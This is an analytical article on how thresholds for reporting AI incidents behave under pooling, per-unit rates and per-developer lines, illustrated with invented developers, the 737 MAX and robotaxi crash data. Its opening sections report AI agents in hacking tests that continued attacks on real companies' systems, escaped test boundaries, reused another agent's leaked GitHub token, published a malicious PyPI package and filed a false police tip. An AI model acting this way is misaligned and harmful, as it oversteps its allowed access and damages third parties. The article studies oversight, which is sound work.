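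The models also behaved differently in response to the shared fault. Google's model stopped once it recognised that it had entered real companies' systems, according to Sabin. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was real but continued the attack in all four of its runs. When Anthropic later recreated such a situation as a test, its Claude Mythos 5 model was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Part of the risk came from the shared environment and part from the particular model, and a pooled count does not separate them.

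On 25 July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, began a hacking test in another shared environment, with internet access deliberately switched on. It identified 19 events in which models went outside the test's boundaries. According to OpenAI, two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol model and the other 17 involved models from another lab. Judging which developer's models were riskier would also require knowing how many runs each made. The events were not independent either, because in one of its two, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that the other lab's agent had left exposed.

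The totals also depended on how hard each company looked. Anthropic's first review used AI agents to search the transcripts, but it missed a set of runs that had internet access. The company found that set, which contained the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* dates the announcement to 9 September. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic's count had risen from zero to three and then to four because it searched for incidents that had already happened. If only one developer in a pool searches this thoroughly, the total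 partly reflects that developer's diligence.

### Adding up unlike things

Pooling works only if every developer counts the same thing, and in 2026 Anthropic changed its view of its own incidents within six weeks. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It then reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence to see whether the models behaved differently. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned with bias, dismissing signs that their targets were real, and it classed both as misalignment. A scheme that counted only misaligned behaviour would have recorded none of these incidents in July and at least three in September.

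Developers can also count the same events differently. Anthropic refers to a single "incident" that the UK institute reported while testing Claude Mythos 5. If Anthropic is the other lab in OpenAI's account, the institute counted 17 events where Anthropic counted one incident.

The units vary too, especially for continuing harms. OpenAI's figure for signs of psychosis or mania is a share of weekly users. An Anthropic study that Gomez and colleagues cite gives a share of conversations, finding that fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations showed a severe potential to disempower the user. A single user may have dozens of conversations a week, so it makes no sense to add or average the two figures. Both also come from one-off studies, whereas a quarterly trigger requires the same measurement every quarter.

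Gomez and colleagues think developers have to agree on categories of harm, then measure continuously, before anyone sets thresholds. Their precedent is Basel II, an international agreement on bank regulation. Banks could compare their operational losses with a tolerance only after they had agreed on types of loss and reported them consistently. If developers don't agree on categories first, each one will in effect choose its own baseline.

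In a companion article, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado extend the point to triggers that detect shared failures or a rising rate of incidents. These triggers need common definitions, compatible data formats and data-sharing agreements between companies. As an easier interim step, they suggest combining summary figures from several companies without waiting for the full system. A pooled total is the simplest way to do this.

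At a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents. It would begin with an agreed set of incident categories and information to share, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. Wong pointed out that governments and businesses that use the models also run into serious failures and near misses. Their reports would add events that developers never see, but the same event might be reported twice, once by the user and once by the developer.

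### A trigger at 30 incidents

Suppose the five invented developers have agreed on definitions and report every incident. A joint office adds up their counts each quarter and acts if the total reaches 30. The expected total in a normal quarter is 20.

| Situation | Expected total | Chance of firing in a quarter | Average wait until it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 20 | 2.2% | 46 quarters |
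| Concentrated rise: E's rate goes up fivefold | 24 | 13% | 7.6 quarters |
| Spread rise: all rates go up by half | 30 | 52% | 1.9 quarters |

If risk did not change, the office would respond to a false alarm about once every eleven and a half years. The average wait, in quarters, is one divided by the chance of an alarm in any one quarter.

Pooling detects the spread rise well. The office has an even chance of noticing it in the first quarter and a 95% chance within a year. A test on A's record alone, with a similar false-alarm rate, would detect the rise less than half as often, even though A is the largest developer.

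Pooling is much worse at detecting the concentrated rise, with a 57% chance that a full year passes without an alarm. During the average wait for an alarm, E would have about 38 incidents instead of the normal eight or so. A separate test on E's own record would do far better, because five incidents where one is normal are hard to attribute to chance.

These figures assume that the office knows the normal total. If it has only one year of data, it must estimate the total from about 80 incidents, and the quarterly figure could easily be off by two by chance. If the true normal total were 22, a line at 30 would give false alarms in 6% of quarters, nearly three times the intended rate. This is a practical reason to heed Gomez and colleagues' warning about baselines, especially for any single developer's record.

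Testing annual totals would make both kinds of rise easier to detect. The normal total would be 80, and a threshold of 99 would have a false-alarm rate of about 2% a year. The total would cross it in about 98% of years with the spread rise and about 39% of years with the concentrated rise. But by the end of a year with the concentrated rise, E would already have had about 20 incidents, and the office would more likely than not have missed the change.

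### Dilution

The weak result for E follows from a simple formula. Let w be one developer's share of the pool's exposure, and let r be the incident rate that every developer normally has. If that developer's rate is multiplied by k while the others stay at r, the pooled rate becomes

w × k × r + (1 − w) × r = r × [1 + w(k − 1)]

so the pooled rate is multiplied by 1 + w(k − 1). E has 5% of the exposure and its rate goes up fivefold, which gives 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2. The expected total therefore goes from 20 to 24.

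The expected total reaches 30 when the multiplier is 1.5, which requires w(k − 1) = 0.5. E's rate would have to be eleven times normal.

| Developer | Share of exposure | Rise needed for an expected total of 30 | That developer's expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2.25 times | 18 |
| B | 30% | 2.7 times | 16 |
| C | 15% | 4.3 times | 13 |
| D | 10% | 6 times | 12 |
| E | 5% | 11 times | 11 |

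Each row adds ten incidents to the total. Those ten incidents raise the risk per agent-hour to a little over twice its normal level for A's customers and to eleven times for E's. Even then, the trigger fires in only 52% of quarters.

In the formula, w is a developer's share of exposure because all five developers in the example have the same normal rate. If their rates differ, w has to be the developer's share of the incidents normally expected. A small developer with a good record then has an even smaller w, so its rate has to rise further before the increase shows in the total.

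Adding developers to a pool dilutes trouble at any one of them, though it makes trouble they have in common easier to detect. In the five-developer pool, E's four extra incidents amount to 0.9 of a standard deviation. If other companies join and the normal total doubles to 40, those four incidents amount to 0.6, while the rise spread across developers grows from 2.2 standard deviations to 3.2.

### Masking

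A fall at one developer can also hide a rise at another. Suppose A improves its safeguards and its expected count falls from 8 to 4, while E's rises from 1 to 5. If the other developers' expected counts don't change, the expected total stays at 20. In the formula, A contributes 0.4 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.2 and E contributes 0.05 × (5 − 1) = +0.2, which cancel out. The trigger at 30 therefore fires in 2.2% of quarters, the same rate as when nothing has changed.

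Because A is eight times E's size, a 12.5% fall in A's rate cancels a doubling of E's. If A's count halves and E's triples, the expected total drops to 18 and the trigger fires in only 0.6% of quarters. The office would then be less likely to act than before, even though E's agents had become three times as dangerous per hour of use.

A pooled count can mask a rise in incidents at one developer even when the other developers' models have not become safer. In July Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests as soon as it saw signs that its models might have reached the internet, and OpenAI reported that Irregular had paused the evaluations involved in its own case. Such pauses reduce the number of new incidents from those tests whether or not the models have changed. If another developer's agents had begun to misbehave in the same weeks, a pooled count of new incidents might have stayed level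 or fallen. The risk of masking is therefore highest just after a large developer has responded to a scandal, when officials may read a falling total as good news.

### What a count does to severity

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further cases, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and described their real-world impact as minimal, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. One of the incidents it had disclosed in July was much more serious. Anthropic explains that Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. A plain count of incidents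 gives that attack and the false police tip the same weight.

A change in the mix of incidents can therefore leave the total unaffected. Suppose one in 20 incidents is normally severe, so the invented pool averages one severe incident a quarter. If the average number of severe incidents then triples to three and the average number of minor ones falls from 19 to 17, the expected total is still 20, and the trigger at 30 still fires in 2.2% of quarters. If the office also counted severe incidents separately and acted at four, it would notice the tripling in 35% of quarters, with a false-alarm rate of 1.9% on that count.

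Giving severe incidents more weight in a single total makes the total noisier, which limits the usefulness of weighting. If each severe incident counts as ten, a normal quarter with 19 minor incidents and one severe incident totals 29. The standard deviation is then 10.9, or 38% of the total, compared with 22% for the plain count. A quarter may have no severe incidents or two instead of the expected one, and either change moves the total by ten points. The trigger line would have to be much higher to avoid false alarms, which would make a rise in minor incidents harder to detect. Separate counts of minor and severe incidents avoid this problem, though each added test brings its own false alarms.

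### The Boeing 737 MAX

A pooled total can improve while one product is exceptionally dangerous, as happened in aviation. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

Worldwide figures improved between the two years. Claims Journal (2020) reported a count of accidents to large commercial aircraft by To70, a Dutch consulting firm:

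| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 160 | 86 |
| Fatal accidents | 13 | 8 |
| Deaths | 534 | 257 |

To70 put the 2019 rate at 0.18 fatal accidents per million flights, significantly lower than in 2018. Each of those years included one of the two MAX crashes.

Accident rates differ widely by aircraft type. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2021) gives the rate of fatal accidents in which the aircraft was a total loss. For all jets from 1959 to 2020, the rate was 0.61 per million departures. For the generation of 737 before the MAX it was 0.09, and for the MAX it was 7.12, about 79 times as high. The MAX rate is based on only two crashes, which implies roughly 281,000 departures.

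Press reports at the time gave a lower accident rate. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites an estimate by industry officials, based on unofficial data, of about two catastrophic accidents per million flights, against one per ten million for the earlier 737. Two crashes at that rate would imply about a million flights, more than Boeing's later figures indicate. But even this lower rate is about 20 times that of the earlier 737.

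Even two crashes can be strong evidence that an aircraft is less safe than the previous generation. At that generation's rate, 281,000 departures would produce 0.025 fatal crashes on average, and the chance of two or more would be about one in 3,200. Boeing's summary lists 35 types of aircraft, and someone checking all of them would be more likely to find a chance result, but allowing for that raises the probability only to about 1%.

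The dilution formula shows why the problem hardly showed in the worldwide rate. To70's figures imply about 45 million flights in 2019. Even if the MAX had made all its departures in that one year, they would have been only 0.6% of the total. Its fatal accident rate was about 40 times the worldwide rate, although Boeing and To70 count accidents slightly differently. With w = 0.006 and k = 40, the worldwide rate is multiplied by 1 + 0.006 × 39, or about 1.23. A count that is normally around ten has a standard deviation of about 32%, so chance variation could easily hide a 23% rise. The true effect was smaller, because the MAX made those departures over more than one year.

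The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could see the danger without the worldwide rate. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a risk assessment that the FAA prepared on 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash. The assessment predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the fleet's life if Boeing did not fix MCAS (The Columbian gives the exact figures as 15.4 and 2,921). It assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a life of 30 years.

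This estimate was high, but probably still far too low. If spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, 15.4 crashes is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years of service. The Ethiopian crash came less than five months after the first, when the MAX fleet had grown to 387 aircraft. The fleet had accumulated at most 161 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so the FAA's estimate implied a less than 2% chance of another MAX crash in that time. The assessment had assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS activated wrongly. The House Transportation Committee doubted this because one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator, while FAA guidance expects a pilot to recognise and react to such a fault within four.

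The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying, relying on a warning to pilots and Boeing's promise of a software fix by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes. Two days after the second crash, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency had reviewed "aggregate safety performance" from the MAX's operators and pilots and found "no systemic performance issues" (quoted in Hoffman, 2019, *Aviation Watch*). By then more than 40 countries had taken the aircraft out of service (Insurance Journal, 2019). The FAA grounded it the next day. A later Department of Transportation review found that the agency had delayed in order to obtain and interpret more detailed data, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*.

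Elwell was referring to figures for the MAX alone, so dilution in the worldwide rate does not explain the FAA's delay. The case does illustrate the arithmetic of dilution, but the FAA failed because nothing required it to ground the fleet, even though it had a separate, alarming estimate for the MAX. That estimate went to a review board in the FAA's Seattle office, and the House committee could not establish which of the agency's senior leaders knew about it.

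## Per-unit triggers

The 737 MAX stood out as soon as someone divided its crashes by its own departures. A per-unit trigger applies the same division to AI incidents. If x is the number of incidents in a period and E is the exposure in the same period, the trigger fires when

x / E ≥ c

where c is the rate at which the scheme acts. Whoever writes the rule also has to specify the unit of exposure, the length of the period and whose figures go into the division.

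For the five invented developers, a threshold of 0.3 incidents per million agent-hours across the whole pool equals 30 incidents in a normal quarter of 100 million hours. It would fire in the same quarters as the pooled trigger at 30 unless use changed. Suppose every developer's use halves, so that the normal total is 10 incidents, and the spread rise then takes it to 15. The total would almost never reach 30, but the rate trigger would fire at 15 or more, which would happen in 53% of quarters. Its false-alarm rate would also rise, from 2.2% to 8.3%, because small counts vary proportionally more.

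### Choosing the denominator

| Denominator | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harm that builds up in one person over weeks | Someone who asks one question counts as much as someone who chats all day |
| Conversations | Harm within a single chat | A two-line exchange counts as much as a hundred-message one |
| Agent-hours | Long tasks with little supervision | A faster model does more in an hour, so its hourly rate can rise even if each action is as safe as before |
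| Test runs | Failures during testing | Runs differ in length and danger |
| Miles | Driving | A mile on a quiet street counts as much as a mile in heavy traffic |

The choice of unit can change which developer looks worse. Suppose A's agents typically work for half an hour on a task and E's for five hours. A then completes 80 million tasks a quarter and E completes one million. Both have 0.2 incidents per million agent-hours, but A has 0.1 incidents per million tasks and E has one. Someone deciding whether to hand over a single task should care about the per-task rate, which is ten times as high for E.

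When Anthropic searched for break-ins during hacking tests, the first review found one incident for every 47,000 runs that could have reached the internet, and a wider search found one for every 120 million transcripts. The second figure makes the same behaviour look about 2,500 times rarer, mainly because most of those transcripts contained no sign of internet access. A denominator should include only activity in which the incident could have happened. Developers could also deliberately lower their rate by adding trivial use to the denominator.

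### Published rates for AI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and about 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic's best-known figure is per conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the exchange would distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe type, potential distortion of beliefs (for example, when Claude confirmed a delusion), appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

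| Event | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | ChatGPT users active in a week |
| The same signs | 0.01% | ChatGPT messages |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | Claude conversations |
| Break-in to a real organisation's systems | 0.002% | Anthropic's hacking-test runs with possible internet access |

The 0.07% and 0.076% figures are close only by coincidence. If each Claude user had ten conversations a week, 0.076% of conversations could mean that 0.76% of users had one affected conversation each, or that 0.076% of users had all ten affected. The published figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

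The events being counted also differ. OpenAI counts users who seem to be in distress, whether or not ChatGPT responded badly. Sharma and colleagues count conversations that could do harm, whether or not harm followed. Only 0.048% of conversations showed clear signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, which they regard as a lower bound because many people never return to the chat to say what happened. The break-ins did happen, but in tests designed to make models attack something.

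Both companies use software to do the counting, and its errors matter a great deal when the event is rare. OpenAI compares its detector to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a detector catches every case of an event this rare and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. The measured rate will be 0.11%, and about ten in eleven of the flagged cases will be false. If an update doubles the detector's error rate to two in 1,000, the measured rate rises to 0.21%, and a trigger set at 0.2% fires even though nobody's behaviour has changed. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with its earlier ones. Sharma and colleagues checked their detector against human ratings, and over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of the human's. This is weak support for the severe rate, since a conversation that a person rated moderate and the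 software rated severe would pass the check.

A single developer's rate can also change because its customers use the product differently. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If software conversations doubled and nothing else changed, the total would grow by 40% and the overall rate would fall by up to 29%, though the risk to someone asking for marriage advice would be the same. Tracking a separate rate for each kind of use keeps changes in the mix of uses from affecting the result.

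The cause of a rise can be hard to establish. Sharma and colleagues saw moderate or severe cases increase between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, but only in conversations on which users had sent feedback. They cannot tell whether the model changed, the users changed, or different people began sending feedback. A rate trigger on those data might have fired correctly, but an investigator would have needed other evidence to explain the rise.

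### Small developers

The main strength of a per-unit trigger is that it puts developers of different sizes on the same scale. In the concentrated rise, A has an expected eight incidents a quarter and E has five, so A looks worse on a plain count. But A's rate is 0.2 incidents per million agent-hours, while E's is 1.0. The pool's rate is 0.24, only a fifth above normal, so someone has to compute E's rate separately to see the problem.

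Small developers' rates are also the least reliable. The standard deviation of a measured rate is √(r / E), where r is the true rate. For the whole pool that is 22% of the normal rate. For developer E it is 100%. Applying the line of 0.3 per million agent-hours to single developers of different sizes, all with the normal rate of 0.2, gives these results:

| Agent-hours in the quarter | Expected incidents | Incidents needed to reach the line | Chance of that by luck |
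|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 80 | 120 | 0.002% |
| 40 million (A) | 8 | 12 | 11% |
| 5 million (E) | 1 | 2 | 26% |
| 0.5 million | 0.1 | 1 | 9.5% |

The developer with 0.5 million hours has the most misleading results. It usually has no incidents, so its rate is zero. In about one quarter in ten it has at least one, and a single incident gives it a rate of 2 per million hours, ten times normal. If the pool contained ten developers of this size, at least one would appear ten times as dangerous as normal in 63% of quarters.

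A quarter without incidents also means little at this size. Even when three incidents are expected, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none, so a clean quarter at 0.5 million hours is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per million hours, or 30 times normal.

One remedy is to require a minimum number of incidents before a rate can set off an alarm. If the smallest developer needs two incidents, its false-alarm rate drops from 9.5% to 0.5%. But if its agents had become ten times as dangerous, the trigger would fire in only 26% of quarters instead of 63%. Adding up incidents over several quarters recovers some of that sensitivity but delays the alarm.

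### Growth at a constant rate

Suppose A's use grows tenfold, to 400 million agent-hours a quarter, and its incident rate does not change. Its expected incidents rise from 8 to 80, and the pool's from 20 to 92. No rate trigger responds, because no rate has risen. The pool would need 138 incidents to reach 0.3 per million, and the chance of that is under one in 100,000. Growth even makes a rate trigger less likely to fire, since A's chance of reaching 0.3 by luck falls from 11% to 0.002%.

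Whether that is a failure depends on what the extra use replaces. If A's agents take over work from people or systems that had more accidents, total harm may fall while A's incidents multiply. If the agents do work nobody did before, the additional 72 incidents a quarter are additional harm. An incident rate per agent-hour cannot distinguish these cases, and few kinds of AI work have a human incident rate for comparison. The office's workload also grows with the number of incidents, since 92 take more investigating than 20.

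A small percentage can also represent a large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at their rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

### Robotaxis and the missing miles

American regulators already collect incident reports from several companies that run self-driving cars, but they do not collect the exposure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, first ordered companies to report crashes in 2021. The current version, in force since June 2025, is set out in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A company must report a crash if automated driving was in use within 30 seconds of it and any of the following happened:

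- someone died or went to hospital;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed or a vehicle needed towing;
- property damage passed a set threshold.

Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly. They do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the crash counts for exposure.

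In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, tried to turn the reports for July 2021 to December 2024 into rates. Removing duplicates cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then removed events that were not on a public road, were not really crashes or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. Finally, they read each description and kept the 159 crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) attributes 149 of these to three self-driving car companies, Waymo (89), Cruise (50) and Zoox (10), and the other 10 to other companies.

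Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published enough mileage data. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo has since published its own analysis covering 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable, 2021–24 (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
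| With injury, 2021–24 (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| With injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The two injury rates for Waymo differ by more than a factor of two, largely because of the counting rules. Waymo includes any crash in which someone alleged an injury, while Teoh and colleagues left out crashes too minor to involve the police. Waymo also raises the human figure to allow for crashes that drivers never report and for the busier streets its cars use. Yet the two estimated reductions relative to human drivers are almost the same, at 81% and 82%. Comparing rates counted under the same rule is therefore safer than relying on a single rate.

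Growth can raise a crash count even as the crash rate falls. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with another 186 by early October 2026. A trigger based on the count would have fired. But Waymo's driverless mileage in the city grew from about 5 million miles in 2024 to about 62 million in the following 18 months, so reported crashes fell from roughly 14 per million miles to at most 6.5. Part of the fall is probably artificial, because the order's new property-damage threshold removed many minor crashes from the reports in June 2025. The same problem affects the newspaper's figures for Waymo's overall rate, which fell from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to under six this year. Teoh and colleagues applied one standard throughout and found a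 smaller improvement, from 1.75 to 1.18 between 2023 and 2024.

Per-mile crash rates also depend on which miles are counted. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to show that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California are driven without a passenger, so dividing crashes by passenger-carrying miles would give almost twice the rate of dividing them by all miles. Empty cars also have no occupants to injure. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged police-reportable, 25 of 31 empty Waymos were in crashes that damaged only property, compared with 18 of 33 occupied ones. More empty driving would therefore reduce injuries per mile even if the cars drove no better. Teoh and colleagues add that if robotaxis put more traffic on the roads, the extra miles could cancel the benefit to the public.

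### One large fleet and several small ones

A rate pooled over all robotaxis would mainly reflect Waymo's, because each fleet counts in proportion to its miles. Waymo had driven just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), so it added about 50 million in the next three months. Suppose a new company drove 380,000 miles in that time and had injury crashes ten times as often as Waymo. With 0.75% of the combined miles, it would raise the pooled rate by only 7%. Waymo's own rate varies far more than that between cities, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles.

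Tesla's AI chief said in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). "Notable" is not a category in NHTSA's order. If it means any crash worth reporting to the police, average human drivers in the IIHS study would have had a 21% chance of avoiding one over that distance. If it means a serious injury, they would have had a 92% chance, going by Waymo's human benchmark. So the record is very weak evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers, and no evidence that they are as safe as Waymo's.

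A small number of crashes can also make a system look worse than it is. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, at 3.6 crashes per million miles against 3.48. But the Austin figure came from two crashes, so one fewer would have halved it. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury-crash rate there was the lowest of its five cities. Waymo now leaves a city out of its comparisons until it has driven enough miles there, and a scheme for AI developers could adopt a similar rule. But, as Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* points out, regulators would like evidence of safety before a company deploys many cars, and only a large deployment can produce it.

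### Cruise in 2023

Cruise was Waymo's main rival until October 2023. That month, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. Cruise stopped driverless operations the same month.

Teoh and colleagues count 38 police-reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars in 2023 and 16 by Waymo's. The data don't include Cruise's mileage, so they can't show how much higher its crash rate was. At Waymo's rate for that year, 38 crashes would take about 22 million miles, compared with about nine million at the rate of human drivers in the places where Waymo operated. An office that added both companies' crashes and divided by the only published mileage, Waymo's, would have got a 2021–24 rate of 2.1 per million miles, which describes neither company, instead of Waymo's 1.28.

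One warning sign that did not require mileage data was the share of reported crashes serious enough to involve the police, which was about 35% for Cruise and 18% for Waymo. This measure can mislead, because a company that reports every scrape will have a lower share, but the order applied the same reporting rule to both companies. An office can calculate it from incident reports alone, even when developers withhold their exposure data.

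The crash that ended Cruise's service was one of 38 that year, so it would hardly have changed any rate. It mattered because of what happened to the pedestrian.

### Adding an absolute cap

A per-unit trigger can also include a limit on the total count, so that it fires if x / E reaches c or if x reaches a fixed number N. The example's pool could have a rate threshold of 0.3 incidents per million agent-hours and a cap of 40 incidents a quarter. In normal times the total reaches 40 in about one quarter in 20,000, so the cap adds almost no false alarms. If A's use grows 3.5-fold at a constant incident rate, the expected total is 40 and the cap fires in about half of all quarters. If A's use grows tenfold, the cap fires every quarter.

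European financial rules already combine percentage and fixed thresholds. DORA's thresholds for a major computer incident include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, as Gomez and colleagues note. The two are equal for a firm with a million clients. For a bank with 50 million clients, an incident would have to affect five million to meet the percentage threshold, but only 100,000, or 0.2%, to meet the fixed one. A firm with 20,000 clients could never meet the fixed threshold, but an incident affecting 2,000 of them would meet the percentage one. DORA applies these tests to single incidents, but the same reasoning holds for quarterly totals.

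A fixed cap becomes stricter as use grows. With A at ten times its old size, 40 incidents across 460 million agent-hours is a rate of 0.087 per million, less than half the normal rate. Developers would have to make their agents more than twice as safe to stay under the cap. That is reasonable if the public will tolerate only so much total harm, but counterproductive if the agents are replacing something more dangerous. So a breach of the cap is better grounds for a review than for an automatic pause. Reviewers can ask what the new use replaced, then raise the cap or require better safeguards. The most severe incidents need their own cap, which could be as low as one. A crash like Cruise's would then lead to action however many miles the fleet had driven.

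Caps for continuing harms have to start above the current level, or they stay triggered permanently. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them with severe potential to distort beliefs, a daily cap of 100,000 such conversations would leave some room for growth. If the rate stayed at 0.076%, the service would reach the cap at about 132 million conversations a day.

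## Per-developer triggers

A per-developer trigger checks each developer's record separately and fires when any one of them reaches its threshold. The simplest version gives every developer the same threshold, which cannot suit developers of different sizes. With a threshold of five incidents a quarter, developer A, which normally has eight, would reach it in 90% of quarters with nothing wrong. With a threshold of 17, A would rarely reach it by chance, but E would reach it in only about one quarter in 50,000, even after its fivefold rise. A compromise of ten works badly for both, because A would reach it by chance in 28% of quarters and E, after its rise, would reach it in only 3%.

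Applying the same rate threshold to every developer does not solve the problem either. Small developers' rates vary more by chance, so a fair threshold has to allow them a proportionally larger margin.

### Lines that depend on exposure

An office can set such lines in three steps:

1. Multiply the normal incident rate by the developer's exposure that quarter, which gives its expected count.
2. Choose the highest chance of a false alarm that any one developer should face, here 0.5% a quarter.
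3. Set the line at the smallest count that the developer would reach by luck less often than that.

Developer E is expected to have one incident per quarter. It would have four or more by chance in 1.9% of quarters and five or more in 0.37%, so its trigger is five incidents.

| Developer | Expected incidents | Line | Line as a multiple of normal | Line per million agent-hours | Chance of crossing by luck |
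|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 17 | 2.1 | 0.43 | 0.37% |
| B | 6 | 14 | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.36% |
| C | 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.38% |
| D | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.45% |
| E | 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.37% |

At least one developer crosses its threshold by chance in 1.9% of quarters, or about once every 13 years. The pooled trigger at 30 goes off by chance in a similar share of quarters (2.2%), so the two rules can be compared directly.

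| Situation | Per-developer lines, one quarter | Pooled trigger, one quarter | Per-developer lines, within a year | Pooled trigger, within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 1.9% | 2.2% | 7% | 8% |
| Concentrated rise | 57% | 13% | 96% | 43% |
| Spread rise | 24% | 52% | 67% | 95% |

The ranking reverses because of where the extra incidents fall. In the concentrated rise, all four extra incidents are E's, which is a very large increase for E but a small one for the pool. The spread rise adds ten incidents, but only four are A's, three are B's, and each of the other developers has fewer still. A's expected count rises to 12, well short of its trigger of 17, and no other developer's expected count reaches its trigger either.

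Testing five records also makes each line stricter. If the office tested only A's record, it could set A's line at 15, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, and would detect the spread rise in 23% of quarters. With the line at 17, it detects the rise from A's record in only 10% of quarters.

Per-developer triggers have less of an advantage over a pooled trigger when the problem is at a large developer. If A's incident rate doubles and the others' stay the same, the per-developer trigger fires in 44% of quarters and the pooled trigger in 38%. A has so much of the pool's exposure that the increase is almost as easy to detect in the total as in A's own count.

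Each developer's line has to change with its usage. If E's agent-hours double and its incident rate stays the same, its expected count is two incidents and its line should be seven. An office that left the line at five would raise a false alarm in 5% of quarters. The office therefore needs each developer's agent-hours every quarter, as well as its incident count.

### Many tests at once

Five tests at 2.2% each would together produce a false alarm in 10.5% of quarters, which is why each line in the example has a much smaller chance of a false alarm. The joint rate rises with the number of developers. If the pool had 50 developers of E's size, all with lines at five, at least one would cross its line by chance in 17% of quarters. Keeping the joint rate at or below 2% would require raising each line to seven, which would cut the chance of detecting a fivefold rise at a given developer from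 56% to 24%.

Testing each model or incident type separately adds tests, and so does testing every quarter. Over ten years, the five developers' lines would have a 54% chance of giving at least one false alarm.

An investigator may care less about the false-alarm rate than about the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. Suppose one of the 50 small developers has had a fivefold rise. With lines at five, about a quarter of the alarms would concern developers that had no rise. Raising the lines to seven would cut that to about 2%, but the office would usually miss the developer with the rise in any given quarter.

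Small counts also make it impossible to set thresholds exactly. *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, a study of control limits for hospital death rates, found that a hospital's true chance of crossing a limit does not always match the intended chance, partly because deaths come in whole numbers. The problem is worst for the smallest developers, because a threshold can be set at one incident or two but not in between.

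### Funnel plots

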